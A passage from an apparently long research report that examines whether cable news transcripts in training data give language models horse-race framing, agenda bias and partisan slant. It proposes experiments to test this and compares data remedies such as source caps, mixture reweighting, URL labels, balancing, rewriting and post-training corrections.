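The last row may be the realistic one. One full copy of the cable archive would make up about 0.5% of the political text in a large corpus. If cable's contest share were 20 percentage points above that of other political text, and a model reflected the average of its training text, the transcripts would raise the model's contest share by 0.1 points. A visible effect would require many copies, strong filtering in cable's favour, or prompts that bring out the cable style.

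Coding errors further increase the number of answers needed. On the Dutch items, GPT-3.5 identified 72% of the conflict frames but also labeled 44% of the other items as conflict. With those error rates, true conflict-frame shares of 30% and 40% would be measured as 52% and 55%, and the test would need about 4,900 answers per model instead of 353.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If each question is answered *m* times and answers to the same question have a correlation of *r*, then n answers are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 353 answers to only ten questions would be equivalent to about 45 independent answers. Asking 353 different questions once is therefore better than asking a few of them every day.

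Another version of the test would control for events by giving a model a politician's campaign speech and asking for a headline. If the speech was about irrigation and the headline was about a rival's embarrassment, the model added the focus on the contest. *Framing the Fray* (2023) made a similar comparison between Indian politicians' campaign speeches and news reports about them. An automatic classifier found a conflict frame in 32% of the reports' headlines, while only 1.1% of the headlines mentioned one of the issues on the researchers' list.

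### Why a high share would not point to cable

Suppose 60% of cable passages, 50% of newspaper passages and 10% of reference passages were mostly about the contest. A model's score of 30% could then reflect either an equal mixture of newspapers and reference works or a mixture of 40% cable and 60% reference works, so we couldn't tell from the score whether cable had contributed. Even a score of 50% could come entirely from newspapers.

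Markers that are common in cable transcripts and rare elsewhere would be better evidence.

| Marker in a model's text | Other possible sources |
|---|---|
| A host who introduces guests, interrupts them and breaks for advertisements | Radio, podcasts, film scripts |
| A greeting, sign-off or segment title peculiar to one programme | Articles and parodies that quote it |
| "(CROSSTALK)", or surnames in capitals before each turn | Transcripts of hearings and radio interviews |
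| A misspelled name that recurs in one channel's captions | Other stations that use the same captioning software |
| An odd argument that one programme repeated for weeks | Partisan websites that picked it up |

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* compares models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic legislators. The same method would work with programmes in place of parties. Each phrase would get a weight:

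weight = log(rate in the programme / rate in other political text)

A phrase that occurs 20 times per million words on one programme and once per million elsewhere would get a weight of about 3, and a phrase equally common in both would get 0. The comparison text has to include newspapers, podcasts and blogs, or the weights will pick out political language in general.

Transcript markers in a model's output mainly show that the model was exposed to transcripts. A researcher would therefore have to look for the markers and horse-race framing together in answers to plain questions, using prompts that don't suggest television.

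### Two models that differ only in the transcripts

To settle whether cable transcripts cause contest framing, researchers would have to train models from scratch with and without the transcripts and keep everything else the same, including the model's design, the order of the remaining documents and the post-training. They would have to find the transcripts by matching text as well as web addresses.

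If cable transcripts are removed from one model's training corpus, other text has to replace them, or that model would train on less text than the other. Random web pages would be a poor replacement because they contain less politics. Newspaper articles about the same events would keep the subject constant, so any difference between the models would come from how cable news discusses those events. A third corpus, with broadcast news transcripts as the replacement, would show whether spoken language alone has an effect.

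Two models trained on identical data can still differ, because training involves random choices such as the starting values of the model's internal numbers. Suppose these choices alone make contest shares vary with a standard deviation of two points. With five models per corpus, the standard error of the difference would be 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more. Detecting smaller differences would require training more models, because asking each model more questions wouldn't reduce the variation between models.

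A small corpus makes this practical and lets researchers test larger shares of cable text. A corpus of 100 billion tokens with the usual 7.9% share of political text would contain 7.9 billion political tokens. The cable archive has about 2.5 billion tokens, so researchers could raise cable's share of the political text from 0.5% to 5% and then 20% without repeating any transcripts. If even 20% had no effect, they could reasonably dismiss the effect of the natural amount, at least for models of that size.

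Small base models answer questions badly, so it would be easier to compare how likely they find two endings to the same sentence. An opening might read "After the House rejected the estate tax bill, reporters asked". One ending would be "whether the Speaker could survive" and the other "what the tax pays for". The score is:

score = log P(contest ending | opening) − log P(substance ending | opening)

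A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the contest framing. Averaging the score over several hundred openings would detect shifts too small to change the main emphasis of a written answer, and nobody would have to code the results by hand. The researchers would still have to test the finished assistants with open questions, since post-training could hide or enlarge a shift.

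The newspaper corpus matters most for interpreting the result. If models trained on cable transcripts and models trained on newspaper articles about the same events used horse-race framing to the same extent, cable would be only one of several sources of that framing, and removing cable transcripts would not eliminate it.

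## Changing the data: filters, mixtures and source labels

A developer who suspects that cable transcripts distort a model's political answers can limit the transcripts, change the mix of text around them, label them, balance them with opposing text or rewrite them. No published study appears to have tried any of these remedies on cable transcripts and then measured the model's politics. The closest evidence comes from research on training efficiency, geography, headlines and partisan fine-tuning.

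A remedy for one suspected effect may do nothing for another. For example, replacing "death tax" with "estate tax" removes some slant but doesn't change a discussion's focus on the Speaker's prospects.

### Removing or capping a source

A cap limits how much any one website can contribute. The software groups documents by web address, counts them, and keeps a random sample from each site that exceeds the limit. A limit of zero removes the site. In this invented example, 30,000 pages carry one channel's transcripts and the limit is 2,000 documents per site:

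| Where the pages are | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The channel's own site | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| An archive of captions | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 small sites with two pages each | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 12,000 |

The cap removes 80% of the pages on the channel's own site but only 60% of all pages that carry the channel's words. It removes nothing from the small sites, which supply a lot of the text in real corpora. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, report that the largest 2% of sites supply about 65% of DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The other sites have roughly 100 documents or fewer each, so no practical cap would remove any of the remaining 35%.

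Slanted text is just as scattered. The counts for Dolma 3 in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* imply that at least 72% of its left-leaning documents and at least 91% of its right-leaning documents come from sites other than the listed news outlets with the same leaning.

A uniform cap on each site's share of documents would also cut English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* more than cable news sites. Wikipedia supplies 0.256% of DCLM's documents, the *Guardian* 0.207% and Fox News 0.066%, while CNN and MSNBC are not among the 50 largest sites. A cap of 0.05% would remove about 80% of Wikipedia's documents, 76% of the *Guardian*'s and 24% of Fox's, but few or none of CNN's and MSNBC's. A developer who wanted to restrict cable news would have to set limits for named channels, which is an openly political choice.

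The limit should be set in tokens because transcripts are long. A thousand hour-long transcripts contain as much text as about 28,000 average documents in C4.

Matching documents against the channels' collected captions, instead of by web address, would find more reposted material, and the limit could then apply to all the matches together. But it would also catch articles that quote a broadcast to rebut it, and removing those could make the remaining cable text more persuasive.

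Even removing all cable transcripts would probably do little about horse-race framing, since newspapers cover politics in the same way. It would do little about the agenda either, because cable makes up a small share of political text. A cap is most useful for keeping one channel from dominating merely because it posts more transcripts. Deduplication can't be relied on for that, since it may leave more versions of one channel's programmes than of another's.

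### Reweighting topics and formats

Developers can also change how much of each kind of writing a model reads. Wettig and colleagues, who sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, looked for the mixture that would most improve two benchmarks: MMLU, which tests knowledge and problem solving, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They followed these steps once for topics and once for formats:

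1. Draw 512 random mixtures.
2. Train a small model, with 50 million parameters, on a billion tokens of each mixture.
3. Measure how well each small model predicts the correct benchmark answers.
4. Fit a statistical model that predicts this result from the mixture.
5. Search for the mixture with the best predicted result, without increasing any category to more than 6.5 times its original share.

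Each set of 512 runs took about 360 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, roughly twice as much as training one of the larger models in the final comparison. Wettig and colleagues then combined the best topic mixture with the best format mixture by multiplying their shares.

| Share of tokens | Original corpus | Mixture chosen for both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 3.1% |
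| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| Politics, in any format | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Education and jobs, in any format | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Science and technology, in any format | 4.1% | 25.5% |

To test the mixtures, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens. Models trained on the original corpus averaged 51.6% on nine benchmarks. Changing only the mix of topics raised the average to 53.7%, changing only the mix of formats raised it to 53.4%, and changing both raised it to 54.6%.

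None of the nine benchmarks measures political leaning, agenda or framing, so the effect on political answers is unknown. The higher score cannot be attributed to the removal of transcripts, because tutorials and academic writing together grew by 31 percentage points while transcripts shrank by 2.4. The DCLM quality filter, which doubles the share of transcripts, produced a higher average of 55.1%. Isolating the effect of transcripts would require training another model on the chosen mixture with transcripts restored to 2.5%.

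If topic and format are independent, the mixture cuts political transcripts from about 0.2% of the corpus to 0.01% and political news articles from 0.7% to 0.3%, although the total amount of political text rises. A model trained on this mixture would learn about politics less from journalism and more from academic papers and reference articles. Of the changes to pretraining data considered here, this one has the best chance of reducing horse-race framing, because it cuts newspaper articles as well as cable transcripts.

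The mixture's effect on slant is hard to predict, since blogs and academic papers have leanings of their own. It would change the agenda, but only by shifting the balance between broad subjects. For example, it halves the share of text about education and jobs because that helped on two benchmarks, regardless of whether voters care about schools. The method doesn't distinguish between topics within politics, such as abortion and immigration.

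A developer could run the same search with a political target by replacing the benchmark answers with the paired contest and policy endings suggested earlier for testing small models. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models. Mixtures predicted for a political target would have the same weaknesses.

### Labelling the source

Source labels identify where the transcripts came from without removing them from the corpus. In Gao and colleagues' method, every document in the first 90% of training begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The software calculates the loss only on the document itself, so the model isn't trained to predict the URLs. The last 10% of training, called the cooldown, uses documents without labels.

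The cooldown is essential. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without labels, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7% after 160 billion tokens of training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match that.

A label could help with slant because a model without one has to infer the source from the text. Its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

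P(next word | text) = Σ P(source | text) × P(next word | text, source)

Suppose that one channel supplies 5% of the passages about a tax and calls it the "death tax" 80% of the time, while all other sources do so 10% of the time. With no other clue to the source, the model should give "death tax" a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%. If the passages are labeled by source, it can learn 80% for the channel and 10% for the rest. But if a user asks a question without a label, the probability returns to 13.5%.

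Labels therefore separate styles without removing them. To benefit from them, a developer would have to either put a suitable address before the user's question or leave cable transcripts out of the cooldown to reduce their influence on unlabelled answers. The second approach is untested.

There is good evidence that web addresses can steer a model trained with them as source labels. Gao and colleagues found that such a model wrote much less toxic text when given Wikipedia's address. It scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when given a trivia site's address and 53.6% when given that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An encyclopedia's address might similarly lead a model to choose the topics, frames and words of a reference work, so labels could in principle influence all three suspected effects.

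For cable transcripts, labels would also restore the channel's name where cleaning or splitting had removed it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) repeated the label at the start of every piece of a long document. However, captions from the Internet Archive would be labelled with the archive's address, so a developer would have to add the channel and programme separately.

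The efficiency gains are less certain. Fan and colleagues found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same. They could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported. Broad topic and format labels did not speed up training, but they did help steer the output. *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests that the level of detail matters, since finely graded quality scores sped up training and coarse ones did not.

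Labelling may cause a more serious problem with short prompts. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden category of a text from a short opening. Many questions to chatbots are short, so labelling could make a model worse at recognizing what kind of answer a question needs.

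### Labels on news and partisan articles

The closest pretraining experiment on news concerns geography. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question about two countries with different answers and counted how often the model preferred the right answer for both.

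| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both kinds of model received the country in the test prompt, so the small difference between them comes from the labels in training. The web address alone provided most of the benefit in predicting news text. This is encouraging for source labels, but questions about a tax have no answer that Fox and MSNBC agree on, unlike the name of a country's census agency, which can be correct or incorrect.

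A test on partisan text exists, but only for post-training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained some versions with a correct label on each response, some with a random label and some with none. They then asked for responses under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and scored whether the model treated opposite sides equally.

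| Training | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Partisan responses, no labels | 49.8% |
| Partisan responses, random labels | 49.4% |
| Partisan responses, correct labels | 64.8% |
| No partisan training | 82.0% |

Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage. Leaving out the partisan responses worked better, although the original model also refused more often. The results held across five repetitions. However, one Claude model wrote the training responses and another graded the answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as evidence only of the effect's direction.

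Labels could also lead a model to judge text by its publisher. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) gave models left, centre and right versions of news stories and swapped the outlets' names. The swaps changed which stories the models selected, and right-leaning outlets generally ranked lower. Replacing each web address with a random code might reduce this risk. Gao and colleagues found that such codes improved benchmark scores as much as real addresses did, so a model can benefit from labels that group related documents without naming the outlet.

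### Adding text from the other side

One way to balance a corpus is to count the left-leaning and right-leaning documents, then add or repeat text from the smaller group until the two are equal. In Dolma 3, that would mean adding right-leaning documents equal to 1.67% of the corpus. At average length, these would contain about 100 billion tokens, or 40 times everything said on the three cable channels in twelve years. Fox transcripts alone could not fill the gap, so a developer would have to repeat other right-leaning text or remove left-leaning text.

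Experiments have given mixed results on whether this would work. Feng and colleagues shifted models' political leanings by training them on partisan corpora, and a later study used balanced survey answers to bring extreme models back towards the middle. But *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the political content of fine-tuning data made no consistent difference to scores. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, since scores in that study depended on the prompt's wording.

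Even if balancing works, people have to agree on what counts as balanced. Equal amounts of Fox, MSNBC and CNN would be almost neutral by the slant scores for 2017–2020, but equal amounts of only Fox and MSNBC would lean right. Balance could also be measured against voters' views, speeches in Congress or the tone of broadcast news. Where the parties disagree about a fact, giving them equal space could mean adding false claims to match true ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* suggests that developers document the political content of their data, and does not recommend equal shares.

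Adding opposing cable transcripts would at most reduce slant. A corpus with equal amounts of Fox and MSNBC could contain more horse-race coverage than before, and it would still contain a lot about presidents and little about schools. The new text would also have to cover the same issues as the old, because conservative articles about taxes wouldn't balance liberal ones about abortion.

### Rewriting transcripts as neutral prose

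A language model could rewrite each transcript as a plain report of who said what. Rewriting the cable archive would be manageable, but rewriting all the political text in a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix would be about 190 times as much work.

Research on readers gives a clearer idea of how far the rewriting has to go. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used language models to rewrite MSNBC opinion headlines that conservatives distrusted. In the first experiment, replacing emotive words with milder ones had no effect on conservative readers. In the second, the models also changed the framing of the issue. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to consider the view they expressed. Liberals didn't react against the changes.

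These experiments measured trust in headlines and did not train any model on the rewritten text, but they suggest that replacing loaded phrases is not enough. In the imaginary House debate, a guest says that families must sell their farms to pay the "death tax". Renaming the tax would still leave it framed as a threat to family farms. A broader rewrite would also mention large fortunes, but the guest never mentioned them, so the text would no longer be a record of the programme.

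Language models are also unreliable for evaluating their own rewriting. Feroz and Kunst used six models to simulate conservative readers, and all six predicted that the milder words would work. The rewrite made no difference to real readers, so a developer who relied on such a check would have wrongly approved it.

The rewriting model can also add its own slant. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles to summarize, and only 4% to 22% of the summaries were centrist. The paper's standard for an unbiased model was one third centrist. That is lenient, because a fair summary of all three sides should arguably be centrist nearly every time. Small Qwen models tended to lean left and Llama 3 models leaned right, so the choice of model could determine which way supposedly neutral text leaned.

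Repeated training on model-generated text makes this worse. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) tracked political posts through several generations of models, each trained partly on text from earlier ones. The share of neutral posts grew, and the posts that remained political tended to move left.

Training text with a neutral tone can still have a political effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned models on dry, factually defensible explanations from think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left, and this shifted the models' ideology. Some of the test questions covered the same subjects as the training text, so the experiment can't show how far the shift spreads. But it suggests that the selection of facts can carry a slant even without heated language.

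Rewriting the transcripts would leave the agenda unchanged unless the model also shortened or dropped stories. It would reduce horse-race framing only if the model cut or added material, because a sentence like "the Speaker lost four votes" is already neutral in wording but still describes a contest.

### What removal would lose, and the case for post-training

Cable transcripts contain spoken political English, with its interruptions and unfinished arguments, and record what presenters and politicians said in public. A model trained without them may be worse at following a debate or checking a claim about a broadcast. MAPLE supports this indirectly. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one continent's news, their models predicted that continent's text less well, and labels did not make up for the missing articles. Transcripts of hearings, podcasts and interviews could replace some of the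 lost speech, but not the record of what the channels broadcast.

Correcting the assistant may also be cheaper than changing the corpus. Changing pretraining data means training a new model, whereas post-training starts from an existing one and, as earlier comparisons showed, can shift its political leaning considerably. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a model for answering matching requests from opposite political sides in a similar tone and with similar helpfulness. They report much less covert bias, no loss of general helpfulness, and improvement on tests not used in training.

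That is stronger evidence about political answers than any change to pretraining data has produced. But the reward addresses only unequal treatment, and a model that described both parties' bills purely in terms of who was winning would treat them equally. Developers would need separate rewards for discussing policy and for covering neglected issues.

Post-training may also hide what a model learned instead of removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and it also called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster because of its effect on the environment. The post-trained version described both neutrally.

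Tam then measured the models' internal activity along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. After post-training, the spread of scores was less than a quarter as wide, but the direction was still there, and artificially strengthening it could bring back partisan text. Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, so the base model's scores can't be read reliably as left or right. The study also covers only one small model from 2024.

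Whether hidden partisanship is a fault depends on the use. A screenwriter may want a convincing imitation of a cable host, and a model needs some knowledge of partisan language to recognize it. But a user's stated politics could also lead the model to use the same language in an answer that ought to be factual.

### The remedies compared

The table gives the likely reach of each remedy. These are judgements from indirect evidence, since no one has tested the remedies on cable transcripts.

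| Remedy | Agenda | Horse-race framing | Slant | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or remove cable sites | Little | Little | Can even out the channels | Counts of documents by site | Misses reposts and loses part of the public record |
| Reweight topics and formats | Only between broad subjects | Best prospect among the data changes | Unpredictable | Benchmark gains in Wettig and colleagues | Also cuts podcasts, lectures and hearings |
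| Label sources | Possible with a suitable label in the prompt | Possible with a suitable label in the prompt | Partial | Harris and colleagues, in post-training only | May hurt answers to short prompts |
| Add opposing text | Little, unless matched by issue | None, and could add more | Possible, with mixed results | Fine-tuning experiments | Needs a contested standard and a lot of text |
| Rewrite transcripts | None without cutting stories | Little without changing content | Partial | Feroz and Kunst, on human readers | Adds the rewriting model's own slant |
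| Correct in post-training | Needs its own reward | Needs its own reward | Strongest | Phan and colleagues | May leave partisan patterns inside the model |

Post-training is the sensible place to start for slant. For horse-race framing, a search for better data mixtures with a political target would be worth the modest resources it needs, because it could reduce this framing at its larger source, ordinary political journalism. Whatever developers choose, they should keep each document's web address and broadcast details through cleaning. These details take little storage, and without them developers can't cap a channel's share of the data, label its transcripts or find out later how much of it a model was trained on.
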